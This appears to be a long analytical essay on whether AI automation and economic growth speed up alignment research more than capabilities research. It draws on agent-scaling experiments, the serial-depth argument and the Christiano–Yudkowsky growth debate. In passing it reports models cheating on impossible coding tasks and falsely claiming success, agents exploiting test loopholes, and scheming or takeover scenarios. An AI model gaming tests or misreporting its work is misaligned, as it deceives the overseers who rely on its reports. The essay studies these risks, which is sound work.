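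In the last row, eight agents that evaluated their own solutions did no better in a day than one agent with a reliable outside score, and two more days didn't help. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to inconsistent measurement, which made lucky results look like progress. Safety researchers who lack a reliable score might therefore get little from extra agents, even on work that would otherwise be easy to divide.

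Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, went up to 100 agents. Their twelve tasks included speeding up programs for AI chips, writing formal proofs and designing structures, and each agent had twelve hours. When agents worked alone and only the best result counted, the first fifty achieved between 81% and all of the improvement that a hundred did. If results are spread in a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is on average:

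expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

The factor a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in agents adds less than the one before, so returns diminish faster than in the logarithmic formula from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents, it scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents copied their teammates' successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team but pulls a large one towards a single approach. The largest teams ran only a few times, though, and better tools might have helped them, since their forum listed only recent and unread posts.

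Sharing notes doesn't reliably prevent duplication, even among a few agents. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a team of four in which two agents duplicated each other's work on two features within 13 minutes, the second time even though one of them had claimed the job in a note. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared experience wrote faster programs for AI chips than independent agents did. But when Wang and colleagues made one agent assign all the work, the team did worse on three tasks than the same number of agents working alone, because the other agents had to wait for instructions.

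Other experiments also found limited gains. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents beat one on three of four tasks. They brought no gain on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which involves training a small language model and so resembles the test Trammell proposed. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the largest team was never the best. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports that dividing a programming job among several agents multiplied the cost but raised the final score only slightly.

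Most of these experiments measure how good a result is after a fixed time, whereas λ describes how much sooner a team reaches a given result. They also use tasks that reward capabilities. They therefore can't show that safety research has a lower λ, but they do show that the alignment teams' problems, such as crowding and early plateaus, also occur outside safety research.

### Thousands of agents for a few hours

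Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. But if the 800 hours in their experiment were split equally among a thousand agents, each would have 48 minutes. A training run could take nearly two hours, so many agents would run out of time before seeing their first result.

With more money, the thousand agents could work for longer and run a thousand experiments in each two-hour round, but they would still have to wait for one round to finish before using its results in the next. They might find the winning method in ten hours if it needed five rounds, but if it needed forty, they would take more than three days, not much less than the nine agents did. Wen and colleagues don't report how many steps the best method depended on, but somebody could find out by tracing it back through the agents' records.

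Hambardzumyan and colleagues offer another way to test the suggestion. They fitted a formula to their scores for up to eight agents:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 800 agent-hours, the formula gives a score of 79 for nine agents working for 89 hours and 64 for a thousand agents working for 48 minutes. The best division is about 21 agents working for 38 hours, which scores 80. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and they concern different tasks. But if the formula is roughly right, a laboratory with a hundred times the budget should use ten times as many agents for ten times as long.

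By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that on one of their tasks, an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 when it worked for twelve hours instead of six, while two agents working together for six hours did better at the same cost. Extra time is useful only if an agent learns from it, so researchers might as well replace an agent that has stopped learning with two new ones.

Compressing months into days therefore seems realistic for problems where experiments are short and a score is available. Compressing them into hours would require a solution with very few dependent steps. Many safety problems need longer experiments. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Forty rounds of two hours take a little over three days, but forty rounds of two days take almost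 three months, however many agents take part. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Work that has no score yet

The two Anthropic studies are strong evidence against the claim that alignment research as a whole is hard to parallelize. When there is a good way to score results, agents can cheaply propose and test methods in parallel, with useful results. But Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much messier.

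Somebody also has to build the tests used to score the agents' work. For the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every test before accepting it, and the tests still missed some side effects. Different teams can build different tests at the same time. Repairing a test is more sequential, because people often discover a loophole only after agents have exploited it, and then have to close it and run the agents again. People also can't build a test for a failure they haven't thought of. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

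They also argue that agents would free human researchers to do vaguer and riskier work that depends on judgement. That would help if the vaguer work can also be divided up well, but much less if it consists of long chains like those in Soares's example.

Anthropic also hopes to shorten these chains of dependent steps in another way. If weak-to-strong methods worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents to evaluate research that has no simple score. Those agents could then work on the vaguer problems too. But the steps of this plan must also happen in order, and the first is to find a method that works reliably outside the setting where agents discovered it. The best method from the April experiment recovered less than half the performance gap on code.

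## Whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety

Training a human alignment researcher takes years, and few people are qualified to do it. A company with one good automated researcher can start a thousand more in an afternoon if it has the chips. The copies know everything the original knows, so unlike Brooks's late recruits, they don't need a month of teaching. When researchers are this easy to copy, their number limits research less than how fast each copy thinks, how good its judgement is and how quickly somebody can check its results. Any of these could favour either safety or capabilities research.

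### How fast a workforce of copies thinks

A forum post from 2023 estimates the size of such a workforce. In its scenario, a cautious group of developers is some months ahead of its competitors. When the next improvement looks too dangerous, the group stops making its models more capable and puts all its computing power into alignment. Its best model took a year to train on a quarter of the world's AI chips. The same chips can run enough copies of the model to write about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second in total, with each copy writing 50 a second. The post assumes that 100 tokens are worth one second of a human researcher's work, and that ten copies can split that work by writing ten tokens each.

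These figures imply 400,000 copies (20 million divided by 50), or 40,000 researchers at ten copies each. Each researcher does one second of human work in a fifth of a second, so it thinks five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does fifteen months of human work in a month. The post gives a figure of only 15,000 researchers, apparently because it includes the longer working day in their speed but not in the total.

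In one month, the 40,000 researchers supply 50,000 researcher-years, fifty times what Soares's imaginary alignment project needs in total. But they couldn't finish the project in a month, because each separate five-year piece would take four months and each 25-year chain would take twenty. The group would still need a lead of almost two years, even with far more labour than it could use.

Even that assumes thinking is parallelizable enough for ten copies to share each second of thought. If one copy has to write all 100 tokens for that second in order, the group still does 50,000 researcher-years of work a month, but each researcher does only a month and a half of work in that time. A 25-year chain of sequential work then takes nearly 17 years.

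Models can now write much faster. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, puts the speed of a leading model on recent chips at about 1,000 tokens a second, twenty times the 2023 figure. The effect on sequential work is large:

| Tokens per second | Copies sharing each thought | Months of work per month | Time for a 25-year chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.5 | 17 years |
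| 50 | 10 | 15 | 20 months |
| 1,000 | 1 | 30 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 | 1 month |

The faster speed is probably optimistic for this purpose. Lermen cites an Nvidia test that passed 1,000 tokens a second with Llama 4 Maverick, a far smaller model than the one in the 2023 scenario. Running each copy faster also usually means running fewer copies on the same chips. And the post's author admits to having more or less made up the conversion rate of 100 tokens to one second of research. If the true figure is 1,000 tokens and the number of copies sharing a thought stays the same, every chain takes ten times as long.

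Still, making AI copies faster weakens Soares's argument more than making more of them, because speed shortens the time needed for research steps that must be done in order. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, but purely theoretical work has no such wait, so speed could help the most conceptual safety work more than it helps the design of large models.

### Who checks the work

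Lermen also compares how much automated researchers could write with how much people can read. Ten thousand agents at 1,000 tokens a second would produce nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the agents' output.

People can skip reading some of the work only if the final result is enough to judge it by. A mathematician, for example, can check a colleague's proof without seeing the notes that led to it. But alignment work often can't be judged by its final result alone.

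In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop this into an argument that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan where each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe to use. The decision depends on an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is wrong, the developers may release a dangerous system while believing they have good evidence that it is safe.

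Some research tasks are "crisp", like proving a theorem or getting a program to run. Others are "fuzzy", meaning nobody can fully specify what a good answer looks like. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Adding more physicists who shared this belief would not have exposed the error, which experiments eventually corrected.

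Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has more of these tasks than capabilities research, where results are easier to measure. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial tests, and judge how well the results apply to the real case.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the institute's alignment team, describes the same difference as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company that wants a profitable AI can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally let it run a business. Each step is a more direct test and a more expensive one to fail, but the company can survive a failure and learn from it. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe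 and then correct the training. One reader replied that AI progress had been fast but continuous, which is also the hope behind the "craft" view of alignment. (The note and the paper come from the same team, so they are worth rather less than two independent opinions.)

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think AI agents would make more undetected errors than human researchers do. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Current models do cut corners when work gets hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

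People can still catch most errors of this kind, and no experiment has compared undetected errors in human and automated alignment research. The argument better supports distrusting a finished safety assessment than predicting how fast research will go. However, research does slow down if each result has to wait for a careful human check.

### What a thousand agreeing reports are worth

Suppose a thousand agents each estimate how often a new model would deceive its users, and the developer averages the results. The average would be very accurate if the agents' errors were independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

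Let each report's error have variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The sum of n errors has variance nv + n(n − 1)ρv, where the second part comes from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of average = v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent reports has variance v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent reports the correlated ones are worth:

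m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, ten reports are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. The total can never exceed ten, however many reports there are. After the first few dozen, making the reports less correlated helps much more than adding to them. If the developer could lower the correlation to 0.01, perhaps by using different models and methods, a thousand reports would be worth 91 independent ones.

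Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers each suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the developer treats the ten papers as independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the papers would then have looked the same whether or not the model was scheming, the chance of scheming is about 2.5%. That is a hundred times higher, although no individual paper contains a mistake.

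A developer could avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, the developer has to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

Nobody has measured ρ for alignment reports written by AI agents, and human researchers also share assumptions. The formula also applies only when people use the reports as evidence. If a thousand agents suggest ways to train a model faster, the developer can run the most promising ones and keep what works. Similar suggestions waste labour but don't mislead anyone. The fields differ here because capabilities researchers mostly need one good idea that passes a test, while a safety assessment often depends on weighing many imperfect pieces of evidence.

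### Capabilities research has fuzzy questions too

Carlsmith compares alignment with other fields by how people judge work in them. In some fields, they can watch a number go up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, argue about what the results mean and test the competing explanations. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue.

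Capabilities research combines normal science with attempts to improve a metric. So does much alignment research, including the agent experiments in which Chen and colleagues reduced measurable failures. Carlsmith is optimistic about the checkable part of alignment because people have judged normal science well in fields like biology and physics. They have been much worse at judging conceptual questions, such as what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet, and disagreements about conceptual questions can last for centuries.

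He takes some comfort in bad checking slowing capabilities research too. Models already cheat on the kind of programming that AI companies depend on. If a company asks its model for a plan to build much more advanced AI, the model may write one that caters to the company's existing beliefs and will fail. Companies also want AI to invent products, set business strategy and look for cancer treatments, and none of this work can be scored quickly. They therefore have a strong commercial reason to get better at judging such work, and some of the methods should carry over to alignment.

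Methods developed for biology could arrive too late to help safety research, because AI may automate capabilities research well before it automates biology. Mistakes in other fields also do less harm than mistakes in safety research, so a level of reliability that satisfies a product designer might not be enough for a safety assessment.

Conceptual research may also be easier to automate than its record suggests. It doesn't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith finds leading models already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But a model can be that good and still be unable to settle a philosophical dispute, and a developer who relies on an argument about a future model needs any dispute over that argument settled.

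### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI judgement on open-ended research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two good papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data that differs from the data it was built for. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

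Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

The agents had started well, with ideas much like the authors' early ones. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that none could work. When AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

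When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made many of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days. They think their agents needed better judgement more than time or money.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they say this could have affected the study. Before the study began, the team surveyed twelve collaborators, who gave a median chance of 30% that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most of those who answered also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The team plans to repeat the study with newer models.

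The results don't show that safety research is harder to automate. The question about personas, which is the closer of the two to alignment, got the slightly better score. But the results do suggest that what agents lack is useful in both fields, and that the field with more open-ended questions will gain less from agents.

Large numbers of AI researchers with mediocre judgement would be much more valuable if there were a reliable way to pick out their good papers. If each attempt had a 2% chance of producing a good paper, a hundred attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one. But experts would have to find it, and reviews like these take days. An AI reviewer that passed 90% of good papers and 5% of bad ones would leave experts about seven papers to review instead of a hundred. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers were that accurate, because they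 had no good papers to test them on.

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, had predicted a similar pattern in March in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026). He expected AI to carry out nearly all well-specified alignment experiments within a year. He expected it to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps doubling the speed of that work over the next eighteen months. He thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at that stage, though he says there is little quantitative evidence about how well AI does at it.

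Suppose a project spends half its time finding the right question and half on well-specified experiments. If AI makes the experiments instant and doubles the speed of finding the question, the project finishes four times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, finding the question could take up no more than a fifth of the project's original time. Capabilities researchers often start with a precise question because a benchmark provides one, so on Africa's figures they would gain more. The gap would close if AI learned to ask good questions sooner than he expects.

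### Ten areas of research compared

One forum writer has tried to forecast the order in which AI will speed up five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The writer ranks the areas by how soon each will make ten years of progress, at today's pace, in a single year, but doesn't give dates. Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that automation should help sooner.

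The overall score is a weighted average of an area's scores on seven factors. The quality of feedback and how little the area depends on computing power have the largest weights, at 2.5 each. Reliance on engineering rather than new insight has a weight of 1.5, and short tasks have a weight of 1. The other factors are commercial incentives (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work (0.4) and the amount of existing data (0.2).

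| Area | Feedback | Little need for computing power | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Oversight of AI on hard tasks | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Pre-training algorithms | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Post-training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
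| Making and selecting data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Software around the model | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is pre-training, where experiments need the most computing power. On average, capabilities research scores 6.45 and safety research scores 5.21.

Capabilities research's lead of 1.24 points is less secure than its size suggests, because the two main factors almost cancel out. Better feedback adds 1.18 points to the lead, but a greater need for computing power subtracts 1.05. Most of the rest comes from engineering, sabotage and commercial incentives, which have much smaller weights. Still, the weight on computing power would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to erase the lead.

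The scores are rough. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and combined personal ratings with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster also deliberately left out how parallelizable each area is, human bottlenecks, and the possibility that researchers will move between fields. The forecast is best read as one person's careful judgement about automation.

### Scarce chips

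The best reason to expect automation to speed up safety research more than capabilities research is that automated thinking may become abundant while chips for experiments remain scarce. Economists' estimates of how well researchers can replace computing power in capabilities work vary too widely to show how much this matters. If the low estimates are right, extra copies of an AI researcher would do little for pre-training, but the chip shortage would hardly slow a safety theorist who mainly needs time to think.

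However, the 400,000 copies in the 2023 scenario use all the computing power that trained their model, so the group can run them only because it has stopped developing more capable systems. A company that hadn't stopped would have to choose between using its computing power to run AI theorists and using it to train new models.

Safety research can also require a lot of computing power. Anthropic researchers who broke down the workings of one of the company's models into recognisable features thought that finding all of them would take much more computing power than training the model. Alignment theory needs the least computing power, so a shortage of chips gives safety its biggest advantage there. But alignment theory also has by far the worst feedback, so it is the area where people are least able to tell whether the AI copies have achieved anything.

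Another forum writer doubts that a shortage of chips would keep limiting capabilities research. In this writer's view, companies rely on bigger training runs partly because careful engineering is expensive. If automated engineers made it cheap, companies would do much more of it and get more out of the machines they have. The forecast also supports this view, since it estimates that three of the capabilities areas with good feedback need only moderate computing power.

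### Who gets the copies

A company can move an automated researcher from capabilities to safety by giving it a different task, while human specialists would need months or years to retrain. This flexibility should help safety more because safety has fewer specialists, although Carlsmith points out that a young field also has fewer good examples to train AI on.

A company that gives safety 6% of its research effort, about the share of computing power that Anthropic reported for a week in July, could raise that share to 50%. Safety would then have 8.3 times the resources it had before, and capabilities a little over half. With a duplication exponent of 0.5 in safety and 0.75 in capabilities, safety research would go 2.9 times as fast and capabilities research 0.6 times as fast. The speed of safety research relative to capabilities research would rise more than fourfold, even though safety work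 is harder to divide. How a company assigns its copies could easily matter more than any natural difference between the fields.

The forum writer who doubts the shortage of chips also doubts that companies would make this choice. If they were going to switch to safety when AI became powerful, the writer would expect them to be spending more on it already. One careful company wouldn't be enough either, since several are likely to have automated researchers around the same time.

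If priorities didn't change and automation sped up both fields equally, dangerous AI and the methods to make it safe would still arrive in the same order. If dangerous AI is ten years away at the present pace and the methods are twenty years away, speeding up both fields tenfold would shorten these times to one year and two years. For the methods to arrive first, safety research would need to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research. This example assumes a common unit of progress, but the two fields don't have one, as the note for the AI Security Institute's team points out. Safety depends on whether the methods for a given level of AI are ready when that level arrives.

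*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, questions whether smarter AI would produce the necessary safety research, because it argues that the main limit on alignment research is institutional capacity. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, when AI is good enough to do it and not yet too dangerous to use. Their forecast assumes that intelligence is the main limit, so that alignment research will become more productive as the risks rise.

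A company might have excellent automated safety researchers but no agreed budget for their experiments, no secure way to let them study its newest model and no one with the authority to delay a release because of what they find. Capabilities research needs institutions too, but companies have already built many of them because they make money from the results. Institutions also take time to build, and running more copies of the automated researchers may do little to shorten it. If the necessary teams and procedures take two years to set up, a company that starts setting them up when its automated researchers arrive will miss the whole critical period.

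## Whether faster economic growth harms AI safety

Economic growth affects research less selectively than automation does, because it gives companies, universities and governments more money for almost everything they do, including both safety and capabilities research. In a 2013 post mainly about growth, Yudkowsky wrote that he had grown up thinking of it as perhaps the main reason life is better now than in the Middle Ages. He still thought growth would be good if technology simply went on improving. But he expected the future to depend on whether people worked out how to build friendly AI before somebody built unfriendly AI, and in that case he thought slower growth was good news.

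Growth adds researchers and computers to both safety and capabilities research, but if Yudkowsky was right about the two fields, capabilities research gains more from them. Suppose both fields have thirty years of work left at their present speed, with a duplication exponent of 0.5 in safety and 0.75 in capabilities. If growth makes both workforces 1% larger throughout, capabilities research finishes 81 days early and safety research 54 days early, so safety research finishes 27 days after capabilities research instead of at the same time.

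Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should take or avoid the chances to speed up economic growth that came their way. He wasn't proposing to slow the world economy deliberately. He thought such attempts would probably achieve little and that many would be risky. To make the choice clearer, he suggested imagining that the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. That world would be as rich as the real one was in 2013, but its people would have had ten fewer years to think. He asked whether work on friendly AI would be in a better or worse position there.

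### Christiano's five claims

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the argument needed too many things to be true:

1. The most important influence on future welfare is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant AI work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on whether somebody has a good theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
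4. Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth.
5. A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant AI work is.

He didn't see how anyone could give any of these claims more than an even chance, and he put the chance of all five being true below 1%. He guessed that even if they were all true, a lasting 1% rise in productivity would make the future only 0.1% worse, or 0.002% for each year it lasted. Multiplying the yearly figure by 1% gives an expected harm of 0.00002% a year. He thought growth's effect on the risk of war alone would be several orders of magnitude larger.

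Yudkowsky called this way of arguing the "unpacking fallacy". Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Before the first moon landing, a sceptic could have listed many things that supposedly had to happen first, some of which would have turned out to be unnecessary. People who make such lists also tend to leave out other routes to the same result, and to overlook that later steps become more likely if the earlier ones succeed.

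His own odds were much higher. He gave 5 or 10 to 1 that the kind of AI people build decides the future. He treated the claims about goal stability and serial depth as a single claim and gave it 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, because any problem that needed a sequence of insights would be enough. He gave at least 10 to 1 that growth affects AI research, and he didn't see why it mattered whether AI arrived soon. If the last odds are taken as 10 to 1, multiplying the three probabilities gives between 51% and 66%.

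Christiano answered that the comparison with past events didn't help, because most events that happen were unlikely beforehand, just as the winning lottery number was. He had assigned a low probability to one specific route by which growth could do harm, and a huge variety of other futures were possible. For example, two approaches to AI might look equally good, and people might happen to choose the safe one.

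Christiano and Yudkowsky each seem partly right. Christiano's figure of 1% is too low for the claims he listed. Five independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, would have a 3% chance of all being true, and these claims aren't independent. Someone who accepts that safety needs a theory of stable goals has more reason to think that the theory takes serial time. Yudkowsky was also right that the argument doesn't depend on goal stability, but he dismissed timing too quickly. Christiano asked whether the main effect of economic growth in 1600 was on how parallel AI research would be. The longer the wait before the important AI work, the more the other effects of growth matter.

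That objection is much weaker than it was in 2013, because the relevant AI work is now plainly under way. But it is also harder to argue that general growth much affects the pace of that work. Computing power for training has been growing so fast that a company with 1% more of it reaches any given level less than three days sooner. One commenter on the 2013 post argued that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could affect it more than growth does. For example, rivalry between the United States and China might slow growth while speeding up research with military uses.

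Growth may also benefit safety and capabilities research unequally. Another commenter wondered whether non-profit organisations do especially badly in recessions. If they do, and safety research relies on them more than capabilities research does, a recession could harm safety research more than the delay helps it.

### What growth doesn't speed up

Christiano also made a positive case for growth. He wrote that speeding up everything equally would be neutral, so the effect of growth depends on which things it speeds up more than others. It speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as improving education, science and government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and he expected it to speed up wars, accidents and the depletion of resources less than proportionally. If people are mostly trying to do good things, growth therefore speeds up good developments more than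 bad ones.

Suppose advanced AI is forty years away and the chance of a ruinous war is 0.5% per year. The chance of such a war before AI arrives is about 18%. If the economy and AI research both move 25% faster while the yearly risk of war stays the same, AI arrives after 32 years and the chance falls to about 15%.

Yudkowsky doubted that moderately slower growth would lead to world wars, and he asked for a specific story in which faster growth made AI safer. Christiano thought it odd to reduce a general tendency to a single story but offered a few. Someone deciding whether to run a dangerous AI might correctly choose to wait, or researchers might be more responsive to good arguments about which approach was safer. Christiano argued that better education and fewer emergencies would make both more likely. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would only bring people to the same decision sooner,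 after less serial work.

His reply works against the idea that a richer society is wiser, because the society facing the decision would be equally rich either way. But it doesn't answer the point about war, because a society that reaches the decision sooner has had fewer years in which a war could start, even if it is no wiser.

The thirty-year example gives a rough idea of how the two effects compare. Faster growth brings advanced AI forward by 81 days. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of some other disaster as bad as unfriendly AI, and the arrival of advanced AI settles humanity's fate one way or the other, those 81 days avoid about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Meanwhile safety research falls 27 days further behind. If the gap between the two fields' finishing dates is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fifty-year range, the loss of 27 days makes safety late in an extra 0.15% of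 cases. (This is close to Christiano's own guess that a lasting 1% rise would make the future 0.1% worse if the story were true.)

So if Yudkowsky's account is certainly correct, the harm is almost seven times the benefit. The two are equal if his account has a 15% chance of being correct. Christiano puts that chance at under 1% and Yudkowsky at more than half, so whether growth is good or bad could depend on whose estimate is right. It depends just as much on the yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is 0.5%, Yudkowsky's account would need a 75% chance of being correct for the harm to equal the benefit, which is more than his own odds imply.

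Yudkowsky's simplified argument was that if growth adds resources to both kinds of research, and the case that friendly AI parallelizes better is weaker than the case that unfriendly AI does, then the best guess is that growth does harm until somebody identifies a stronger effect in the other direction. This gives the likely direction of one effect, but not its size. If the odds are 2 to 1 that this effect is harmful, and it would be equally large if it were beneficial, the expected harm is a third of what it would be if harm were certain. He admitted that the many pleasant side effects of growth might together outweigh this harm. He also said that the debate had made him question his conclusion, which had previously seemed obvious to him, though he hadn't rejected it.

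### How much depends on a sudden takeover

The two men also disagreed about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected what he called a local "foom", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. If that happens, the world economy and international relations matter little compared with whether the project that built the AI has worked out how to give it the right goals. Christiano thought a very fast local foom was unlikely.

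Christiano put numbers on a similar disagreement in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He said that others might give a two-thirds chance that the developer of advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, while he might give a quarter. He didn't think this difference was enough for either side to be confident. He also thought the outcome depended more on how people behave, such as how much they invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements, than on technical research done in advance. If he is right, it matters more whether growth makes people more cooperative.

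But the interview also weakens one of his arguments from 2013, when he compared AI to a dam that engineers need to understand before they build it. It seemed ridiculous to him that adding engineers would make someone more likely to find a makeshift way to build the dam before they understood it. The comparison is reassuring if the builders can wait until they understand the dam. But in 2018 he described the main problem with AI as competition, where nobody can risk going slowly because others won't. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large. When several groups are racing to build the same dam, hiring more engineers could lead one group to finish before anybody understands it.

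### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, accepted for the sake of argument that safety research parallelizes less well than capabilities research, but thought this should make economic growth good for safety. If the economy grows while the population stays the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do, in sequence, work that would previously have taken several people. Even if the number of AI researchers at any given time stays the same, each has in effect worked for longer before a newcomer has to start learning from the beginning.

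On this view, growth is more like slowing down time than speeding it up. For example, a researcher whose car drives itself has more time to think. Grace suspected that people who think growth shortens the time available imagine it making everyone else faster and forget that it makes them faster too.

She and Yudkowsky were describing different kinds of growth. Let p be each researcher's productivity and N the number of researchers, so that:

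speed of a field = p × N^λ

If growth raises p equally in both fields, both speed up equally. If it raises N equally, the field with the higher λ gains.

In Soares's example, chains of alignment work take 25 years and advanced AI is 26 years away. If every researcher becomes 25% more productive at every step, the alignment work takes 20 years and AI arrives in 20.8, so alignment still finishes first. If the number of researchers instead rises by 25% and capabilities research can be divided perfectly among them, AI also arrives in 20.8 years, but the alignment work still takes 25 and finishes more than four years too late.

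Growth in productivity therefore removes the harm Yudkowsky feared, but by itself it doesn't change which field finishes first. It could help safety more than capabilities by avoiding handovers between researchers. Suppose a problem takes sixty years of work and a career lasts forty. One researcher has to pass the problem on to another, who needs years to learn what the first one knew. If the first researcher were 50% more productive, they could finish it alone. This helps most where knowledge is hard to pass on, as people say it is in alignment theory.

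Grace's objection is weaker if productivity gains don't speed up the research itself. A self-driving car might turn an eight-hour working day into a nine-hour one, an increase of about 12%, but only once. Better factories may well make chips cheaper for someone training a model, but they don't make a theorist think faster. Grace recognised that growth might speed up some things without improving people's ability to think and prepare, but she thought this wasn't obviously true and would need a separate argument.

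Grace's assumption that the number of researchers stays the same is also doubtful. Richer societies can afford to employ a larger share of their people in research, and the increase in American researchers that Jones observed was much faster than population growth. Some recent growth has also paid for computing power, which adds to capabilities research without adding researchers. Growth has evidently had both the effect Grace described and the one Yudkowsky feared. Her objection applies best to tools that make individual researchers faster, such as a good proof checker, and least to investment in new laboratories and data centres.

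### Risk per year and risk per step

Christiano later developed the idea that speeding everything up is roughly neutral in the long run. If the people of 1800 had had the technology and wealth of 1900, he wrote, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same later events would have happened a hundred years sooner. He argued that faster progress helps people cope with problems but brings the problems forward at almost the same rate, because people create nearly all the serious ones themselves. He put the yearly chance of doom from natural disasters and contact with aliens at less than 0.01%, so he saw only a tiny benefit in getting through history a year sooner. He considered it about ten times as important to change which kinds of progress happen first.

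He had also become more cautious about the social benefits of growth. He distinguished the effects of being rich from those of getting rich quickly, and thought it speculative to claim that fast progress makes a society better at handling its problems. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2013.

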